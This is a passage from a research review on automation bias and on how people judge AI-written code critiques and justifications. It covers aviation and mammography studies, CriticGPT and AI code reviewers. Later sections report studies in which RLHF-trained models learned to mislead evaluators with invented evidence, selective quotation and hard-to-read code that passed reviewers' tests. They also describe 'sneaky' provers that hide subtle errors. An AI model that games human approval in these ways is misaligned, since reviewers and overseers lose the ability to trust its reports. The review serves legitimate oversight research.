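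Studies of clinicians are a better guide to what happens when a model reports no problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which ten readers examined mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool had missed, their median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they did better with it than without it. The tool gave no written reasons for leaving cancers unmarked. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers it had missed.

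## Pilots and operators relying on automated advice

In the 1990s, aviation psychologists found that people whose automated aids displayed only a short instruction made omission errors like those of the mammogram readers. Their experiments show how far people defer to automated advice given without reasons, which is the baseline for judging what a written justification adds.

### Instruments that were always right

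Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, had 80 students each complete eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. If a student missed a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

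Half of the students had an automated aid, which announced these events in a corner of the screen and told the students what to do. Over 100 events, the aid gave no message six times and a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and told them the gauges and map were always accurate. The other students had only the gauges and map.

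| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka's discussion says that students with the aid handled 65% of the unannounced events correctly, but the average in the results works out at 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same error rates as the table.)

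The unaided students look almost perfect on the unannounced events partly because the scoring counted pressing the wrong button as noticing the event. The same rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain why the aided students missed about 14 times as many events as the unaided students. Following wrong instructions was just as widespread. Of the 39 students in the analysis, only one ignored all six wrong instructions, and nine followed all of them.

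Even so, the aid raised the overall score by five points. Students with the aid got about 11 more ordinary events right, but about six more wrong among the 12 events where the aid failed (the last row minus the first). The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event.

The aid's instructions were right about 94% of the time, close to the share of Anthropic's candidates that outside firms confirmed. Before reading any justification, a reviewer of those candidates therefore has about as much reason to accept the model's findings as these students had to follow the aid. The rate at which reviewers accept wrong findings with fluent arguments can't show, on its own, that the arguments persuaded them.

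### Following an aid they doubted

On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, so they didn't overestimate it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two accounts of the bias, one in which people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut and another in which they trust the machine too much. The students' guesses fit the shortcut account better.

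In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66). Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), although Skitka's text describes this relationship the other way round. Suspicion may have made those students check more, or checking may have shown them more of the aid's mistakes. How well stated trust predicts behaviour in aviation is still an open question, according to *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025).

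These results don't fit easily with the idea that people check advice when checking takes little effort. The students could have caught every wrong instruction by glancing at another part of the same screen, and they knew that what they saw there would be true. But a glance took their eyes off the moving target, and they were flying for course credit, with little to gain from being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account can accommodate both facts, since it holds that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Still, evidence such as a gauge or a proof of concept doesn't protect reviewers merely by being available, because they have to look at the gauge or run the proof of concept.

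### A false engine fire

Professional pilots have far more training and practice at reading instruments than these students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested such pilots in 1998 for *Automation Bias*, using a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. In the most striking event, which Aviation Today describes, the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them that they could consult five other indicators of a fire.

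Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down (all of them, according to a later review). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some of the pilots also misremembered what they had seen. When Mosier and colleagues asked how they had reached their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" signs that would normally accompany the event but had never appeared. Nobody had described those signs during the flight, so the pilots apparently filled in the gaps from their knowledge of what a real fire looks like.

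A written justification could make this kind of false memory more likely, because it names the supporting evidence. If a model writes that no caller checks the length of a buffer, a reviewer who has looked at two of the five callers might later sincerely record that none of them checks it. No experiment described here has tested this in code review, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with reviewers' own accounts of what they verified. A log of the files they opened and the tests they ran would be better evidence.

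Mosier and colleagues did not vary whether pilots had the alerting system, so their experiment can't show how many would have shut down the engine without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made a similar comparison, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

### Accountability, training and a second crew member

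Mosier and colleagues tested whether making the pilots answer for their decisions would help, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

In a later experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students did make fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An experimenter's request may add little for professional pilots, who already answer for every flight, whereas students in a simulator start with almost no responsibility. Auditors are probably closer to the pilots. A security team can still choose what its reviewers answer for, but if it counts only closed tickets, it makes them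 accountable for speed.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. The experimenters told a third of the students that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and another third that they had to. They told the rest that they had to check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

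| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the explanation of the errors clearly helped. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, but left the number of omission errors unchanged. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member had a detectable effect.

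Security teams often rely on a warning to check the tool's output and on a second reviewer who must approve each decision. In the study of pairs, the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to solve as well as the instruments to watch, so a second reviewer who can concentrate on the finding should do better than they did. But a second reviewer who has a separate queue to clear and sees the same justification as the first may add very little.

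### Complacency and attention

Automation researchers also speak of complacency, when operators stop monitoring a machine closely enough to notice when it fails. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

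Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This describes the students with their joysticks and also a maintainer who reads vulnerability reports between other jobs. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. According to the review, training and instructions can't prevent automation bias either, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's training result is compatible with this, since the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A more recent example is the trial in which ChatGPT misled doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI output.

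An operator's attention can fail at several points. They might act without looking at the instruments, or look at one and skip the rest. They might also notice that a gauge contradicts the automated aid but decide that the gauge matters less. The hardest failure to prevent is looking at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, because the operator has followed the instructions. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a justification and then opens the function may think they see the flaw it describes, even though the code contains a check that rules it out.

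Experiencing failure seems to change people's behaviour more than a long run of success does. A security team could therefore plant findings it knows to be false, to remind reviewers that the model makes mistakes and to measure how many of the planted findings reviewers accept. Reviewers would lose some time on each one.

### Aids that show their reasoning

The aids in these experiments gave people only an instruction to evaluate. Later research on agent transparency, much of it for the US military, added displays of the machine's reasoning. The rationale, according to a National Academies presentation, is that a person and a machine agent making decisions together need to understand each other's intent, reasoning and expected outcomes. One of the frameworks it lists, by Jessie Chen and colleagues, divides what an agent can display into three levels. The first covers its goals and current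 plan, the second its reasons and the constraints it considered, and the third what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display showed more of the levels, people were better at using the agent's sound recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones, and they took no longer to decide.

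An improvement in both directions means that operators got better at telling good advice from bad. The type of error also matters, because the operator had a fact that the agent lacked, and a list of what the agent had considered could reveal the gap. The Microsoft developers who knew that a web address came from an internal database were in a similar position. If the alert had listed "web address: source unknown, assumed external", a developer could have corrected it at a glance.

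More detail about an agent's reasoning doesn't always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated convoy of a crewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed one and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong, and the operator accepted or rejected each one while also watching camera feeds for targets. The researchers measured complacency by how often people accepted wrong recommendations, and also counted how often they rejected right ones.

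In the first experiment, operators had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Some saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, some also saw its reasons, and some saw both plus ambiguous information. Adding the reasons alone made operators less complacent. With the ambiguous information added, complacency returned, performance fell, and operators' trust matched RoboLeader's reliability less well.

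The ambiguous information was meant to make the agent more transparent. Apparently, it gave people something else to interpret with no indication of how it should affect the decision, and accepting the recommendation was easier than working that out. A security tool could have the same effect by adding a severity score, a confidence level and three paragraphs on possible compiler protections to a sound two-line reason. Each addition might be accurate, but a reviewer who can't tell how they affect the verdict could be worse off than with the two lines alone.

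In the second experiment, operators had information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals appeared to matter more. People who can already see the relevant facts may have less need for an agent to explain them. This suggests that a justification is most useful to auditors when they don't know the code, which is also when mistakes in the justification are hardest to notice.

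Seeing a machine's reasoning may not restore people's confidence in it after they have watched it fail. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study, led by Julia Wright, in which people watched a robot make a mistake. The researchers tested whether people would consider the robot less reliable even when they could see its reasoning, and the title suggests that they did.

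### Displays and paragraphs

The transparency experiments are more encouraging than much of the evidence on free-form justifications, perhaps because a transparency display has fixed contents. Its designers decide in advance what an operator needs to know, and it shows the same items whether the recommendation is good or bad. A paragraph that a language model writes to support a finding has no fixed list of items, so it can omit an awkward fact without leaving a visible gap, as the partial comments did in the experiment with assertions.

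Operators can also compare a display with a map or a gauge that doesn't depend on the agent. In an audit, reviewers could use the source code and the running program for the same purpose. A structured justification might have separate entries for where the attacker's data enters, which checks it passes, which callers the model did not examine, and what happened when someone ran the proof of concept. A reviewer could check each entry against the code, and an entry such as "callers not examined: 3" would be hard to overlook.

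Such a layout wouldn't be enough, because the students in Skitka's study had accurate, visible and easy-to-read instruments and still followed most of the wrong instructions. It would probably help more if the tool ran the proof of concept itself, on a system the model can't alter, and showed the result beside the verdict. The reviewer would then see the evidence without having to decide to look for it.

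Designers of convoy displays also have an easier job, because operators choose between a few routes or plans and the same few considerations matter each time. In a security audit, the decisive fact may be of a kind that no entry on the form covers, such as a setting in another file or a promise in the documentation. A completed form could then make an incomplete investigation look finished, much as a machine's list of comments can keep a code reviewer from searching elsewhere.

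## OpenAI's trained critics for model-written code

When a model's account of its own work leaves out a mistake, a second model might point it out. OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. The critiques were meant for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Their ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the contractors overlook a bug, the training can reward the model for writing it.

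OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. The study used GPT-4 models that are long out of date, but it compared people's reviews with and without a model's critique on code with known bugs. Few studies of security tools have done this.

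### Learning from planted bugs

Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, but it did not strictly enforce this.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems. The contractor also gave each critique a final score for overall quality.

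A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall rankings. OpenAI then trained the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

Contractors planted bugs in the code because critiques are hard to rate without a known bug. A rater may not be able to tell whether an obscure claim is true, or may not notice that a critique missed something important. Raters who knew about a planted bug agreed with each other more often, and critics trained without this data did far worse in automated tests. But raters knew the truth only about the planted bug. They agreed less about whether a critique contained nitpicks or covered everything serious, so a plausible false claim could still have earned a good score.

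### Trading coverage against false claims

A CriticGPT critique quotes passages from the code and comments on each one. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. To control this trade-off, OpenAI added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

The procedure forces the critic to start by quoting a passage and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, then makes the critic quote another passage in each and samples four continuations again. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

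r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique has two passages and a score of 1.0, while another has five passages and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

Raising λ therefore makes the critic more likely to report problems. At its usual setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most, because testing each one would have required a separate run of the whole training process.

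### A path check that a reader can test

One programming task asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function converted the requested path to its full form and checked whether it started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that this was insecure because an attacker could use a directory with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location).

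The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` passes the check because it starts with `/safedir`, but the file is in a different directory. A reader who doubts the critique can verify it without trusting the model, by comparing the two strings or running the function.

CriticGPT suggested comparing the paths with Python's `commonpath` function, which returns the part of the directory path they share. In this example they share only `/`, so the new check would correctly reject the file. But `commonpath` also works on the text of the paths and does not follow links, so a link inside `/safedir` to a password file elsewhere would still pass the check. A reviewer who confirmed the bug and pasted in the suggested repair would have fixed only one of the two vulnerabilities named in the critique.

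Both mistakes occur in real software. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a file-access tool for AI models that could open files outside an allowed directory if their paths began with the same text as the directory's path. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a similar flaw in the same tool, involving symbolic links.

The rest of CriticGPT's critique was less useful. It warned that opening the file in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the task had not asked for more than read access. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated this kind of issue. The comment names no input that would cause harm, so a reader cannot test the claim. They also write that at least one of the critic's comments in another example, about encryption, describes an invented bug, but they do not identify which one. A reader without some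 knowledge of cryptography would struggle to identify it.

### More bugs found, and more invented

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on errors ChatGPT had made itself. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. The figures below are for ChatGPT's own errors. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals, so the table converts them to approximate 95% intervals.

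| Comparison | How often raters preferred the former | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over unaided contractors | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT over unaided contractors | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT over ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |

An earlier rater had already caught these errors, so the results don't show how well the critic would do on natural errors that people miss.

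On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know particular code libraries.

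Written critiques also revealed bugs that a verdict alone missed. The team trained separate models only to judge whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Trad and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-5.4's descriptions of code and its verdicts.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than those of unaided contractors. The teams balanced coverage against false claims better than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of λ, so the contractors must have had some ability to tell its good comments from its bad ones.

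### Did the critiques improve people's judgement?

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted person's critique, not how often anyone correctly accepted or rejected code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) likewise notes that the CriticGPT results are preferences or comparisons between critiques.

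Assisted contractors started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones. A contractor who submitted the form unchanged would have matched CriticGPT's coverage without reading any code, so the gain in coverage is weak evidence that the critiques helped people notice bugs. The deletions are better evidence of judgement, because contractors had to decide which comments to remove. Contractors may have added few comments because CriticGPT's comments anchored them, as in the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, or because CriticGPT left little to add.

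Before comparing critiques, the raters also read a description of the known bug, which an auditor wouldn't have, so they could easily see which critiques had found it. Every program in these tests contained a known bug, so the results don't show whether a critique would lead people to reject sound code.

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe one experiment that did test people's judgement directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution to a difficult competition problem from two options, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. They could not run the code, but some of them saw a critique of each solution. Because everyone had to choose one solution, a general tendency to accept or reject code could not affect the score. This makes the experiment a good test of whether people can tell correct code from incorrect code.

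The critiques made no significant difference, despite the benefit seen in the preference ratings. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a good critique could do, but it is the closest the team came to testing an auditor's decision.

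A further test used ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, another person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

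The critic probably found real errors that the first rater missed. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate check that did not select answers this way. The people in the first group had also just read an argument that the answer was flawed. Some may have accepted a false criticism, and the researchers had no independent record of which answers were wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

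McAleese and colleagues list other limits that matter for security: the programs were short, the critic couldn't explore a larger project, and the study didn't cover bugs spread across many lines. They also warn that critics might introduce consistent new biases into people's ratings, which RLHF could then build into the model.

### Reviewers that have to earn their interruptions

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) states that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment in practice. By late 2025, OpenAI was using a different kind of reviewer daily, one that can search the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

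Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. They judge a comment by its expected benefit:

P(correct) × C<sub>saved</sub> − C<sub>verification</sub> − P(incorrect) × C<sub>false alarm</sub>

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that the comment is right or wrong. The other three terms are what a correct comment saves, the effort of checking a comment, and the damage from a false alarm. A correct comment can still have a negative value, for instance if it points out a typo in someone's private notebook.

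Suppose a comment takes ten minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another twenty, and a correct comment saves an hour. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the bug is a vulnerability that would take forty hours to deal with later, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. A setting that suits everyday development could therefore hide comments that a security auditor should see.

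However, the formula treats each comment separately. An auditor who had just dismissed seventy-nine false comments might not read the eightieth carefully, and several Microsoft developers lost trust in their scanner after far fewer mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible. For checks used in training, where no developer has to read the comments, they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

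Other companies have also prioritized avoiding false alarms over making more comments. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that Copilot's developers first aimed for thoroughness but found that users preferred fewer, more important comments. Copilot now leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false positives, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

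Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The actual error rate could be higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. OpenAI reports that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its reviewer's comments, which is stronger evidence that the comments are useful, although people sometimes make unnecessary changes.

Independent figures vary with what researchers count. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex, but they can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code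 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. Developers rejected 67 comments as incorrect, but only four of those involved something the agent had made up. In 112 other cases, developers explained that the code was deliberate. The typical false alarm in this sample was therefore a misunderstanding of real code, as in curl's more recent vulnerability reports. Developers were most likely to resolve comments that came with a ready-made code change, which is easy to apply whether or not it is right, and less likely to act on long, complex ones.

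Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects adopted 45.2% of the changes reviewed only by AI agents, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. They blame the gap in part on noisy comments. But they measured noise only in rejected changes, by searching the comments for keywords, so they can't show that adopted changes had better comments. Projects may also leave the changes they care least about to the agents.

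### When critics agree on an invented bug

Models can easily produce arguments that correct code is wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judged correct code as failing its requirements. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the same in reviews of small hardware designs, where models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking models for their reasoning before their verdict produced the largest improvement. The researchers still advise treating the explanations as claims to verify, especially from a model that often rejects code.

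Adding more critics may not remove a false claim. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to challenge the finding, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular vulnerability. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered ones. A single practical test showed that it did not exist. A reviewer who saw only the agents' arguments would have found no dissent, so counting how many models agree is a poor substitute for running the test.

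The bugs that an AI reviewer misses are also hard to count. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs their reviewer could find, but those bugs came from an earlier review model's comments that people had confirmed, so a kind of bug that both models overlook would not appear in the test. They call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also say fewer adopted changes have needed later bug fixes, but give no figures.

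## Models trained to win human approval

OpenAI built CriticGPT because contractors who overlook a bug can end up rewarding the model that wrote it. The same kind of training could affect the justifications that reviewers read. If raters reward whatever convinces them, a model may become more persuasive without becoming more correct, even if nobody intends it to.

### How approval can rise without correctness

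In RLHF, developers want correct outputs, but raters can only report whether an output looks correct to them. If raters favour confident answers regardless of whether the answers are correct, a reward model trained on their ratings will probably also score confident answers higher regardless of correctness, and the language model will learn to write such answers.

Suppose a company trains a code-auditing model to win human approval and tests it on 100 pieces of code before and after the training. The company planted the vulnerabilities itself, so it knows which verdicts are right.

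| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 60 | 60 |
| Right verdicts that reviewers approved | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Wrong verdicts that reviewers approved | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Overall approval | 61% | 75% |
| Reviewers' mistakes | 31 | 41 |
| d′ | 0.93 | 0.26 |

The model is right just as often as before, and 12 of the 14 extra approvals were for wrong verdicts. Without the known answers, the company would see only that approval had risen by 14 points, and might conclude that the model had improved.

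The correct answers have to come from something other than reviewers' approval, such as planted bugs or thorough tests. Reviewers also shouldn't know which version of the model wrote a verdict, and they shouldn't judge the same code twice.

### Reading questions and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For the reading task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model in two separate runs. One run used a general reward model, based on people's preferences between chatbot answers on the public site Chatbot Arena. The other used a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgements of arguments about reading questions.

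For the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python solutions to difficult problems. The team didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests like these. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

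Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

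Wen and colleagues measured how often outputs were correct, how often evaluators approved them, how often evaluators were mistaken, and how often they approved wrong outputs. They calculated the last rate from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they compared both versions on the same questions.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
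|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −1.8 points | little change | little change |
| Approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The figure of −1.8 comes from *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that discusses the experiment.)

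With the general reward, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The share of outputs that are both right and approved equals

(approval − error rate + correctness) ÷ 2

The share of answers that were both right and approved rose by only 0.1 points, since (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) ÷ 2 = 0.1. The other 9.3 points of approval must have gone to wrong answers. Evaluators therefore became more likely to accept answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

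Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few easily misled people can't explain the result. The programming result is the least certain because it had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

### How wrong outputs came to look right

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence for wrong answers. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence fitted the answer better and the arguments were more consistent. Some arguments also quoted the passage selectively, so a reader who looked up the quotation would have found it.

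After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, and the program often passed them all. In one case, the program written before training put its main check in a separate function, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The program written after training passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

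Testing the code is a reviewer's best defence against persuasive prose, but training for human approval weakened that defence too. A model rewarded whenever someone accepts its patch could likewise learn to write patches that pass the tests reviewers usually run. A team therefore needs to measure correctness with more thorough tests than the ones its reviewers write.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct outputs. Correctness then improved, and wrong outputs misled people much less than after the original training. But because this training didn't reward good explanations, the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

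### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated almost nine in ten of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

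The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the whole passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

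This seriously challenges the reading result, but Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when wrong, and only a test with human evaluators could show that.

The programming setup had similar flaws. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their article, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect.

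In a reply published there, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, since real people with limited time can't check a long document either. They also point out that they never rewarded deception directly. However, their paper presented the setup as standard and didn't mention the missing passages. The paper therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

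The experiment is still relevant to security because a company could easily repeat its flaws. A rater who sees a justification without the rest of the program is in much the same position as that reward model. Training on such ratings would reward arguments that sound right to someone who can't check them.

More recent work has found a similar pattern in how models write. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These measures of wording don't measure how many errors readers would miss. Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluation by Wen and colleagues with a newer model.

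### Training a model to be checkable

Developers could instead reward a model for writing text that a weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment that did this with grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions to convince the verifier of a right answer when its role is "helpful" and a wrong one when its role is "sneaky". The researchers then train a new verifier on solutions from both roles, including ones that fooled the previous verifier, and train a new prover against it.

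The prover writes several solutions to each problem. If V is how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that group, the reward is

a × b × V if V is above zero, and −1 otherwise

Here a is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and b is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A right solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 in the helpful role but loses 0.8 in the sneaky one. Ordinary RLHF can give a convincing wrong answer a high reward, but here the helpful prover loses points for it.

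The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. A sneaky solution from a late round divided 1,150 by 400, gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounded up to four gallons. The rest of the working was sound, but the error made each flatmate's share $100 instead of $75.

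Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge solutions from the helpful prover, with 45 seconds for each. The people had played no part in the training, but they judged solutions from later rounds more accurately and quickly. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those it wrote before training, and it solved substantially more problems.

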